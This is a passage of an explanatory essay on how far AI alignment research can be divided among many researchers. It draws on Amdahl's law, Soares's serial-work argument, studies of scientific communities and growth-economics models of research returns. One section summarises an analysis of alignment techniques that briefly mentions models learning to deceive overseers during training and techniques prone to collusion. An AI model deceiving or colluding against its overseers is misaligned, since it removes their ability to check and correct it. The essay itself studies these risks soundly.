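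The gap in the row for 40 people is wide because the order of work matters. If all 40 begin with the short pieces, they finish 160 of the 180 in twenty years. Twenty people then do the last twenty pieces, and four others start the chains, which end in year 45. If four people had started the chains on the first day, everything would have been finished in year 25, twenty years earlier.

Computer scientists use the upper limit in another form, called Amdahl's law. It gives the speed-up, S, from using n processors instead of one:

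S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here s is the share of a single worker's time on the whole job that would go to parts only one worker can do at a time. For Soares's task, s is 25/1,000, or 2.5%, so 600 researchers are about 37.6 times as fast as one. However many people join, they can't be more than 1/s, or 40, times as fast as one.

Soares's task contains 100 person-years of sequential work, divided into four chains that can run side by side, so it takes at least 25 years. It is easy to get s wrong here by setting it to 10%, the share of the work that is sequential. The formula would then limit the speed-up to ten and give a minimum of 100 years, which would be right only if the four chains had to follow one another. Knowing that a tenth of alignment is serial is therefore not enough to work out how long it will take.

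The upper limits in the table assume that researchers are interchangeable. Soares has argued separately that alignment researchers often aren't, and if he is right, those limits are too optimistic.

### Why theory might not divide

Soares bases his case for long chains of sequential work on the history of mathematics and physics. He thinks it would be hard to get something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, unless some researcher withdrew for several years to rebuild the basic concepts. Rebuilding a concept can't be divided among several people.

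Soares also thinks that fields often form around ideas that are subtly wrong. The next generation learns enough technique from the flawed version to grasp the problem, and is young enough to find a new way to see it. He sees this pattern in analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. He quotes the physicist Max Planck, who held that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and younger people grow up with it. If alignment needed three rounds of this, a huge field would still struggle to complete them in five years, and even 25 years seemed fast to him.

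Observing current AI systems is much easier to divide among many people working at once. His clearest example is a kind of psychology for machines, in which many people with good enough tools for seeing inside an AI might work out what it is thinking. He doubted that researchers would get that far, but if they did, he could imagine most of the person-years spent on alignment going into such work. He placed much of today's research somewhere between this and pure theory.

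Some research can be done only partly in parallel, though. A reader pointed out that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, also has sequential steps, such as working out how to interpret a new type of network. Some interpretability work also had to wait for better AI. According to the reader, people can mostly make sense of what larger image networks learn from photographs, but not what small ones learn from handwritten digits.

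If other chains of work depend on AI systems that don't exist yet, slowing AI down today delays those chains too. The most valuable time would then be after such systems appear and before they become too powerful. One reader guessed that each doubling of roughly that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Another replied that the period's length is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand how it works.

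Soares expected a handful of years at most, because several groups would probably make the same discoveries at about the same time, secrets would leak, and excited people would convince themselves that it was fine to continue. Even if the best scientists all turned to alignment at that point, with plenty of money, they might not have time for the sequential part.

### When a leading scientist dies

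Researchers can test Planck's remark about how science works, and *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) did so for the life sciences. From 12,935 leading researchers, the study identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. It used an algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords to find the 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent papers. It then matched these with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by leading scientists who were still alive. The comparison helps separate the effect of a death from the normal rise and decline of a research topic.

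After a star died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and within five years this had offset the fall. Many of the extra papers were influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but drew on newer ideas from outside. Few of the stars had been in a position to keep them out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the prospect of challenging someone so eminent was enough to put outsiders off.

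This fits part of what Soares says, because a field's direction did depend on who was in it, and new approaches arrived after a leader died. It gives less support to the idea that a field has to wait for a new generation. The newcomers weren't necessarily young, and only about 1% of the papers in these subfields came from first-time authors. Earlier studies also found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. If trained outsiders can supply the new approach, a field might get it sooner by recruiting them while its leaders are still alive, though the study didn't test this.

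The comparison with alignment is loose because the study looked at progress within a settled framework, which the new papers didn't overturn. Soares is concerned with replacing the framework itself. The life sciences also differ from fields like pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and suggest that fields where people mostly work alone may change more easily. They add that strong leaders may be good for a young field, because shared assumptions let people build on one another's work.

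The newcomers also didn't publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. Paper counts don't measure how long it takes to find a new concept, so the study neither confirms nor refutes a figure like 25 years.

### Engineering, craft and guesswork

One critic noticed that Soares's historical examples were all mathematical or theoretical, and called such work almost uniquely serial among human activities. Engineering is usually much easier to divide among many people, as the speed of technological progress in wartime shows. A defender replied that the examples were theoretical because nobody knew even in principle what aligning an AGI would involve, so it wasn't yet an engineering problem. Once somebody had invented the framework, the defender said, an enormous number of engineers could help.

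That reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Developers now have methods that make current models behave fairly well, and large teams can improve those methods in parallel. Hubinger and Leike both accept this, but they think the harder cases are still to come. It is still unclear whether aligning systems that people can't check is an engineering problem that can be divided up.

Another critic found Soares persuasive only if success means a comprehensive theory. The critic thought it might be enough to have techniques that work on current systems and slightly better ones, even if no one can fully explain why they work. As in Garriga-Alonso's argument, each aligned system could help align the next, as long as the techniques stayed ahead of the systems. The critic called this "alignment escape velocity" and expected it to work because AI would take at least a few years to progress from the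 level of a dull human to that of a brilliant scientist, and longer to go far beyond it.

Alignment practiced as a craft, with help from each generation of models, still requires some work to be done in sequence, because researchers can't get help from a model before it exists. But this approach replaces one long series of dependent steps with many short ones, and AI researchers that think faster than people might shorten them further. The approach fails if a new generation of models arrives before people have learned to control the previous one.

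Soares's defenders deny that they demand perfection. One of them quoted a standard that would count an AGI as a success if it carried out a decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. They think existing techniques aren't on course to meet even that standard. So they disagree with the supporters of a craft more about whether current methods will keep working than about how much safety is enough.

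Even someone who accepts that some research forms long chains of sequential steps may not know which work belongs to them. A third critic argued that putting serial work first assumes that planners can recognise it, when they may learn how to allocate researchers only from the results of parallel work. When asked to explain, the critic made the weaker claim that not knowing which work is serial makes it less important to favour work that looks serial.

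The toy task gives some idea of how many extra people this ignorance requires. Suppose that twenty lines of theory might be long chains and only four of them are, but nobody can tell which until someone has worked on each for five years. One person starts on each line, and after five years the sixteen on false leads move to the short pieces. The false leads waste 80 person-years, but 44 people can still finish in 25 years, only four more than before. If nobody can identify the real chains until the end, finishing in 25 years takes 56 people. A field with people to spare can start on every plausible chain at once, but however many people it hires, it can't cover a chain that nobody has thought of.

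### The cost of losing two years

If Soares is right, alignment researchers should be very reluctant to speed up AI. Christiano has been less worried about this. In the 2013 exchange, he argued that speeding up everything equally would be neutral, so the effect of growth depends on which things it speeds up more than others. He said that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, and that they are mostly trying to do good things. It speeds up wars and accidents less, and does not speed up ageing or natural disasters at all. Yudkowsky answered that people would still reach the decisive choices about AI sooner, with less time for deep theory beforehand.

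*Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarises a conversation in which Christiano took a similar but more tentative view of AI progress. He thought faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that other considerations offset this, such as the possibility of using AI against other existential risks. He was highly uncertain about the overall effect. This is weaker than claiming that faster progress is roughly neutral for alignment, because someone can be unsure whether an effect is good or bad and still expect it to be large. He also thought a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of its money sped AI up.

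In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano said the largest uncertainty was how hard the problem is. The second largest was how people behave, including how much they invest in safety and whether they can reach agreements. He thought people's behaviour mattered more than technical research done in advance, although 10% more research would be incredibly cheap and a similar change in behaviour would be "a kind of epic project". On this view, losing a year of theory does some damage, but the outcome depends less on theory than Soares believes.

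A reader asked Soares to be more quantitative, since nearly everything people do affects AI timelines somewhat and may have other, larger effects. This can be done with his toy task, where losing two years is fatal because AGI is known to be 26 years away and the chains are known to take 25. Suppose instead that the chains take 25 years but AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. If there are enough researchers for the rest of the work, they have a 62.5% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. If every possible arrival date were two years earlier, the chance would fall to 57.5%.

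Losing the two years then lowers the chance of success by five percentage points, and research that used them up would be worth doing if it raised the chance by more than that in some other way. Losing two years would make no difference if the chains took only five years, or if they took 100, because in that case the researchers would be too late anyway.

Whether divisible work can make up for lost time depends on how many people the field has. With 40 competent researchers, having the 900 person-years of divisible work already done would not bring the finish forward at all. With only 20, the whole task takes at least 50 years, and having that work already done would cut this to 25.

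## What extra research directions add

In Soares's toy task, researchers are interchangeable, but in 2023 he argued that highly skilled alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a newcomer who can lead research starts a new research direction, with its own assumptions and methods, and this doesn't speed up anyone else's. Helpers can make a leader perhaps twice as fast. He had tried a few ways to get several capable leaders to lead research in the same direction, and none had worked.

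He illustrated this with what he called a crappy toy model, in which every leader's approach works, but only after 30 years of study. The first solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader started, whether there is one leader or a thousand. Extra leaders save no time here, unlike the extra people in his four-chain example, who could share the divisible work. Only helpers save time, by cutting the 30 years to 15.

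### The wait for the first success

One reader found it odd to fix the finishing time in advance and suggested treating it as random. If each direction takes 30 years on average, with the same chance of success in every year it remains unfinished, then 30 separate directions produce their first success after one year on average. That is as fast as 30 people would finish one such project if their work combined perfectly. Another reader agreed that separate directions can help a lot, but pointed out that each might still need a minimum time before it can succeed.

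One formula covers all of these views. Let each direction take a fixed minimum of m years plus a random time that averages τ years. Once the minimum has passed, a direction succeeds at a rate of 1/τ a year, so n independent directions together succeed at a rate of n/τ a year. This gives

average time to first success = m + τ/n

| Assumptions | 1 direction | 5 directions | 20 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
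| m = 30, τ = 0 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| m = 10, τ = 20 | 30 years | 14 years | 11 years |
| m = 0, τ = 30 | 30 years | 6 years | 1.5 years |

The top row is Soares's model, and the bottom row is the case where separate searchers do as well as a team. In the middle row, going from one direction to five saves 16 years, but going from five to twenty saves only three. No number of directions brings the average in that row below ten years, because m sets a minimum time for each direction, as serial depth does for a whole task. The exact distribution of the random part matters less. If a direction were equally likely to finish at any time between 10 and 50 years, the averages for 1, 5 and 20 directions would be 30, 16.7 and 11.9 years.

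The formula assumes that all the directions start together. Suppose instead that one direction is already past its ten-year minimum and needs another 20 years on average. If 19 new directions start today, the average wait for the first success falls from 20 years to about 8.5. But the new directions can't succeed in their first ten years, so they don't help if AGI arrives before then.

It may therefore be better to support existing leaders than to find new ones. Suppose three helpers double a leader's speed, which halves both m and τ. Twenty people who each follow their own direction take 11 years on average to reach their first success, but the same twenty would take seven if five of them led and each had three helpers. This works only if enough people are willing to help, and Soares complained that people who can lead research rarely join someone else's project.

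### Directions that attracted many groups

Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, replied that some directions had grown substantially in the previous couple of years, with several groups working on each. His examples were mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Hilton thought this work was much easier to divide among many people than the directions Soares had in mind, though it couldn't be divided completely. He acknowledged that Soares didn't value it as highly.

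These examples show that able people sometimes join an existing direction, but they don't show that researchers stack in Soares's sense, because a field can have four times as many people without reaching its goal four times sooner. Testing whether researchers stack would require knowing how far each field was from its goal before and after it grew.

Hilton had another explanation for the leaders who work alone: if someone has followed a direction for years without persuading anybody else to join, it may not be very productive. He expected promising directions to gain momentum over time. He also suspected that some researchers were too keen to invent their own strategy. He used his own judgement to find plausible approaches, then gave more weight to other people's views when choosing between them. He expected that as AI improved, people would see more clearly which directions were worth pursuing,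 and theory would turn into practical methods that many groups could test and refine.

Soares's failed attempts to combine researchers are weak evidence too. One reader argued that several failures are normal, because hardly any large project finishes four times sooner with four times the people, and a good researcher shouldn't expect to also be a good manager. Another reader recalled brilliant people working together on a hard problem with great success. The reply was that people remember successful programmes, such as Apollo, and forget ones like Project Orion, a nuclear-powered spacecraft that never flew.

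Separate directions can also help one another, because people who enter the field late can read what others have tried and spend less time on ideas that look good at first but don't work. If this cut the minimum time a newcomer needs to succeed from 10 years to 7, the first success among 20 directions would come after 8 years on average instead of 11.

### When directions can fail

Soares's toy model assumes that every approach eventually succeeds. Several readers thought it more likely that most approaches lead nowhere and that nobody can tell which until someone tries them. In that case, trying more directions raises the chance of succeeding at all. If each of 50 directions independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

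But the directions might all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they do, and that all of them would then fail. For each direction to keep an overall 5% chance of success, its chance when the assumption is correct has to be 0.05/0.6, or about 8.3%. The chance that at least one of n directions succeeds is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.917ⁿ), which is about 59% for 50 directions.

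| Directions | Chance of a success if they are independent | Chance of a success with a 40% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |
| 20 | 64% | 49% |
| 50 | 92% | 59% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 60% |

The shared flaw makes little difference with ten directions, but it accounts for almost all of the remaining risk with 200. Someone who knows only that each direction has a 5% chance of success can't tell which column applies, so good estimates for individual directions aren't enough to produce a good estimate for the field.

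This affects which direction to add next. If 50 directions already share the possible flaw, a 51st of the same kind raises the overall chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A direction that doesn't depend on the same assumption raises it by about 1.2 points, even if its own chance of success is only 3%. A funder who ranked the two proposals by their individual chances would choose the 51st similar direction, which adds less.

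Failures also lengthen the wait for the first success, because only the directions that work count towards n in the formula. With 50 independent directions that each have a 5% chance of working, an average of 2.5 work. If m is 10 years and τ is 20 years, the first success takes about 20 years on average when at least one direction works, compared with 10.4 years if all 50 worked.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined shared weaknesses among safety techniques that a developer might combine in one system. The arithmetic is similar to that for research directions, because they assume that one working technique is enough. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together.

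One study compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, feedback from another AI, or the judgements of a supervisor weaker than the model itself. These three are easy to add to current training methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven depend on what a system learned in alignment training carrying over safely to new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own. Developers who chose it would probably have to accept a less capable system.

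Some combinations looked better. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, might fail if the model learns to deceive people early in its training. Debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, might expose such deception but has most of the other weaknesses. If the two methods are compatible, together they cover nearly everything on the list except the problem of new situations.

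Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and some of their judgements are inconsistent. For example, in their table they mark a technique called iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also studied particular techniques, whereas Soares was mostly thinking about broader research programmes. Their results make shared flaws plausible but don't support any particular figure, such as the 40% above.

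### How to divide people between directions

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem, in which researchers' individually sensible choices add up to a bad one for the community. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can either use X-ray images or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist chooses X-rays, but only model-building can find the answer.

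To find a better division, Kitcher wrote the chance that a method succeeds with n people as

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly its chance rises as people join. He assumed for simplicity that at most one of the two methods can work. If N people are available, the best number to put on the method with the higher p is then

N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

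If this number is N or more, everyone should use that method. Otherwise some people should work on the method that looks worse.

Suppose there are 40 chemists, p is 50% for X-rays and 20% for model-building, and k is 0.1. The formula puts about 25 chemists on X-rays and 15 on models, which gives a 61% chance of success. If all 40 use X-rays, the chance is only 49%, because the last few add almost nothing.

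Kitcher also showed that selfish motives could produce a division like this. Suppose the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist then has a reason to leave a crowded method for a neglected one, even if the neglected one is less likely to work. With the same numbers, they stop moving when 33 are using X-rays and seven are building models, which gives the group a 58% chance of success, close to the best possible. On this model, ambitious newcomers who start their own directions may help the field.

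The result changes if a method needs a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's other version, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. If a method needs 20 people to reach its full chance of success, ten people have half that chance, but one person has only about 0.7% of it. Someone who switches from a popular method to one nobody else is working on therefore gains almost nothing, so everyone may stay where they are. Kitcher's remedy was for laboratory directors to move their whole groups at once. Having fifty alignment researchers each explore a different direction alone is a good way to search if progress depends mostly on one person's insight, but not if every direction needs a team.

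Continental drift is an example of why unpopular ideas may deserve support. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations indicated that moving continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway, and geologists later accepted that continents do move. Hilton's argument that a direction without followers is probably unproductive would have counted against du Toit's work. The argument may still be right on average, but geology benefited from the few people who kept working on an unpopular theory.

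Kitcher admitted that real scientists don't know these probabilities exactly, but defended the assumption that they do as a normal idealisation. His assumption that people can tell whether a method's answer is correct is more troublesome for alignment. The formula for the first success also depends on this assumption, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people might not recognise a wrong theory of alignment until it is too late.

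Suppose 50 directions each have a 5% chance of producing a correct theory and otherwise produce a wrong one, and that the available checks pass every correct theory and a tenth of the wrong ones. On average, 2.5 correct theories and 4.75 wrong ones pass, so only about a third of the theories that look successful are right. Doubling the number of directions doubles both figures and leaves that share unchanged. Without better checks, a larger search finds more correct theories but doesn't make it easier to pick out a correct one.

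### When sharing results leads people astray

A community can also make the opposite mistake and give up a good idea too soon. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two think it probably is, so only they test it. The new treatment is better, but by chance both tests slightly favor the old one. After the four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46%. So nobody tests the new treatment again, and further work with the old one can't reveal the mistake.

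If the optimist hadn't heard about the other test, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56%. She would have run another test and might have discovered the truth.

Zollman then simulated larger groups thousands of times. In some groups, everybody saw everybody else's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The ring settled on the better option more often but took longer, because misleading and accurate results both spread slowly. He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found that groups with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower.

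*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) describes how most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause of ulcers after an influential 1954 study convinced them that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. Work published in the 1980s showed that bacteria could live there. If fewer people had known about the 1954 study or trusted it, someone might have kept looking for a bacterial cause.

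Later work found that communicating less does help, but only under narrow conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with other settings. In Zollman's version, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%, so they were very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

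The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. But the fully connected group needed 20 rounds on average, and the ring needed 1,977. For a field that may have limited time before powerful AI arrives, taking a hundred times as long to avoid an error rate of less than 1% would not be worthwhile.

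Rosenstock and colleagues found that communicating less helps mainly when there are few researchers, each round yields little data and the theories are nearly equally successful. A small theoretical direction in alignment could meet the first two conditions. However, Rosenstock and colleagues warned that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) tried to make the simulation more realistic by using a changing network built from data on real social contacts. The simulated community could reach the correct view, but did so less often than communities on most of the artificial networks tested, and the results again depended on the settings.

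In all of these simulations, researchers who keep testing both options can eventually tell them apart. They may not be able to do this with theories of alignment that differ only in their predictions about systems much more capable than people.

Some ways of keeping a neglected idea alive sacrifice less than withholding results. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that some researchers should keep exploring theories that look less promising, and that communities should demand more data before they reject a theory. *Better than Best* reports simulations in which groups sometimes did better when members copied a randomly chosen solution that improved on their own than when everyone copied the best one available. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods of this kind work because they keep several solutions available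 while the group is still deciding.

The variety has to end eventually, though. In Zollman's 2009 model, either limited information or extreme initial beliefs could preserve a useful division of labour, but with both, the researchers never agreed. Alignment leaders who each start their own direction are already quite stubborn. If they also ignore one another's results, the field could have many directions and still fail to settle on one that works.

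## How duplicated effort lowers the return on more researchers

Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to everyone else. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at the AI research organisation Epoch AI, explains how this affects the return on more researchers. A country that doubles all the labour, machines and land it uses to make goods can at least double its output by doing everything twice. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't guarantee twice as much progress, because a second paper describing the same algorithm is mostly worthless. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

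The earlier formula for the first success among n research directions assumed that all the directions were different. When groups choose without consulting one another, some will choose the same direction, so n groups will explore fewer than n directions.

### A hundred groups, sixty-three approaches

Suppose there are k possible approaches to a problem, and each of n groups picks one at random. A group misses any particular approach with probability 1 − 1/k, so all n groups miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. The expected number of approaches that somebody tries is therefore

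k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

If 100 groups each pick one of 100 approaches independently and at random, they cover about 63 approaches on average. About 37 approaches have no group working on them, 37 have one, and 26 have two or more.

| Groups | Approaches tried, out of 100 | Chance that the next group tries a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 61% |
| 100 | 63 | 37% |
| 200 | 87 | 13% |
| 400 | 98 | 2% |

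Fashion makes duplication worse. If each of the 100 groups has a 50% chance of picking one of ten fashionable approaches, and otherwise picks at random from the other 90, they cover about 48 approaches. If that chance rises to 80%, they cover only about 28. Crowding is still sensible if the fashionable approaches are much more promising, as in Kitcher's example of the chemists and X-rays, but it is wasteful when people choose an approach mainly because others have.

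A complete plan would assign one group to each approach and cover all 100, but a rough plan helps surprisingly little. If a plan divides the approaches into ten areas of ten and assigns ten groups to each area, but the groups choose at random within their area, they cover about 65. Knowing what others are doing helps more. If 50 groups choose at random and announce their choices, and the other 50 then choose at random among the approaches nobody has taken, they cover about 74.

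Real approaches aren't as separate as this. Two groups that both say they work on interpretability may be studying different things, so counting groups by topic can overstate duplication. It can also miss duplication when groups describe the same problem in different words.

Many scientific discoveries have been made more than once. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. But such cases don't show that scientists crowd together more than chance would predict, because random choice alone would put two or more groups on 26 of the 100 approaches. A list of known cases is also a poor measure of wasted effort, because it leaves out people who dropped a project when someone else published the result first.

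Some duplication comes from serial depth. When a discovery makes the next step possible, everyone waiting for it can start on that step at once. In a field with a few long chains of dependent steps, only a few steps are open at any time, so extra researchers will often work on the same one. Telling them to spread out wouldn't help much, because they would have no other useful step to work on.

### What the exponent measures

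Growth economists describe the return on extra researchers with a single number. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the usual equation to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research effort at a given time, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The parallel-returns exponent, λ, measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, and if λ is 0, extra researchers make no difference. Economists call the loss when λ is below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect.

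The equation also gives the time needed to reach a fixed target. If effort stays constant, A^β rises by the same amount, βθI^λ, every year, so the time is proportional to 1/I^λ. The value of β affects how long the task takes, but it cancels out when we compare a small field with a large one. For a task that would take 100 researchers 20 years, or 2,000 person-years, the results are as follows.

| λ | Time with 400 researchers | Person-years they use | Researchers needed to finish in 10 years |
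|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 2,000 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 7.1 years | About 2,800 | About 250 |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 4,000 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 15.2 years | About 6,100 | 3,200 |

In the top row, researchers stack, in Soares's sense. In the other rows, a larger field finishes sooner but uses more person-years on the same task. In those cases, an estimate of W is incomplete without the number of people who will share the work, because a figure for 100 researchers is too low for 400.

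The coverage calculation suggests that λ depends on the size of the field. If progress is proportional to the number of approaches tried, λ is about 0.68 when a field grows from 50 groups to 100, 0.45 from 100 to 200, and 0.18 from 200 to 400. It falls as the field runs out of untried approaches and recovers when somebody thinks of new ones. An estimate of λ from a crowded field may therefore be too pessimistic for a small one.

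*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a meta-analysis of published estimates, found an average of around 0.2. Taken literally, that means doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 15%. The meta-analysis also found some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates depended on how the studies were done. For example, the average was higher in studies that counted research labour and lower in those that included only rich countries.

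There are good reasons not to apply the 0.2 estimate directly to alignment. Such studies typically measure output by counting patents or estimating productivity across a whole economy. Erdil and colleagues point out that a change in patent law can alter the number of patents without changing the research, which would make λ look too low. They also warn that the newest researcher may be less productive than the average one. If a field doubles in size by hiring weaker researchers, its progress will less than double even if nobody duplicates work. So λ includes losses from hiring and management as well as from duplication, and we can't tell from a low value which of them is responsible.

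A more basic problem, according to Erdil and colleagues, is that the available measures of research effort rarely fit the data better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean that effort has no effect on progress. They think a serious measure should at least do that. A more plausible explanation is that the data are too noisy to show how large the effect is, since few people would conclude that there is none.

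### Crowded researchers or harder ideas

Even good data may not be enough to separate λ from β. Suppose research effort grows by 4% a year and technology grows steadily by 2% a year. In the equation, the growth rate of A can stay constant only if the gain from extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty. This requires

λ × 4% = β × 2%

so λ/β is 0.5. But λ could be 1 and β could be 2, or λ could be 0.2 and β could be 0.4, and the past would look the same. The two pairs differ about what happens if a funder suddenly quadruples the number of researchers. With the first pair, progress becomes four times as fast, and with the second only about 1.3 times.

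By 2020, for example, keeping the density of computer chips doubling at its usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, progress had become 18 times harder. If λ is 0.5, the larger workforce supplied only about 4.2 times as much useful effort, so progress had become about 4.2 times harder.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need data from periods when effort changed abruptly, such as a boom or a funding cut. Erdil and colleagues show that estimating the equation's three unknowns takes measurements of technology on at least four dates, and more if the data are noisy. Steady growth is the worst case because later measurements add little information to earlier ones.

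Recent work on AI doesn't readily give a value of λ, because the estimates are of ratios like λ/β. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published estimates of the returns to software research, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. His own estimate for AI efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli says that λ can be identified only jointly with the other parameters. A ratio of 1, for example, is consistent with λ and β both being 0.2 or both being 1. The ratio is useful for asking whether AI research could accelerate itself, but someone deciding whether to expand a research field needs λ.

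Economists also disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, accept that the number of researchers has risen considerably relative to productivity growth in most sectors, but deny that this shows each researcher is achieving less. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that firms' patents per unit of research input have been rising. The percentage increase in patents associated with a 1% increase in research input has also been flat or rising. That figure is related to λ, so this is some evidence against duplication getting worse as research expands. However, firms grew less than before for a given growth in patents, and patent counts don't distinguish trivial ideas from important ones.

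*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival account of growth that relies on neither duplicated effort nor ideas getting harder to find. In these models, a larger population develops more kinds of goods, so the research effort per good stays the same and each good improves at the same rate. If this is right, data for whole economies reflect the effect of spreading extra researchers over new products. Such data are little help in predicting the effect of adding researchers to a single problem, which is the case that matters for alignment.

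### A ceiling on usable effort

If λ is constant and above zero, then however small it is, enough researchers can make progress as fast as anyone likes. With a λ of 0.2, for example, ten billion times as many researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers joined the team with today's tools, they wouldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them into practice and test them, probably several times over.

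*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a gentler change to the equation. A growing population of AI researchers could divide up the easiest tasks first, leaving work that is harder and harder to share. One version makes the growth rate proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Quadrupling a field of 100 researchers then raises the growth rate by 30%, compared with only 15% for a field of 10,000. The growth rate still has no upper limit, but each further increase takes far more people.

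Trammell proposes an actual ceiling. He adds an input called parallelization technology, which covers whatever people need to divide research, coordinate it and put the results together. His example is software that lets many AI agents work as a team. The effort that counts is then limited by whichever is scarcer:

usable effort = the smaller of raw research effort and parallelization technology

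If a field's tools and methods can absorb 600 researchers, growing from 150 to 600 speeds it up by the usual amount for its λ. Growing further to 6,000 adds no more speed until someone finds a way for the field to absorb more people, which is itself a research problem and takes time.

Trammell argues that AI developers could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many computer chips they had. Even if each parameter in a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. With today's storage technology, a building that held them all would be far too big for light to have crossed it since the universe began. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results.

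Trammell developed the model to study what happens when AI systems automate AI research. In the standard account, better software lets developers run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers then improve the software further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the speed of past software progress with the growth in research effort behind it, and concludes that the software probably improved faster. In the standard model, this is a sign that progress would keep accelerating. Trammell thinks the comparison is informative but incomplete, because the result also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. He describes three cases:

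1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research effort grows, the ceiling doesn't matter and the standard result holds.
2. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology being developed, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising.

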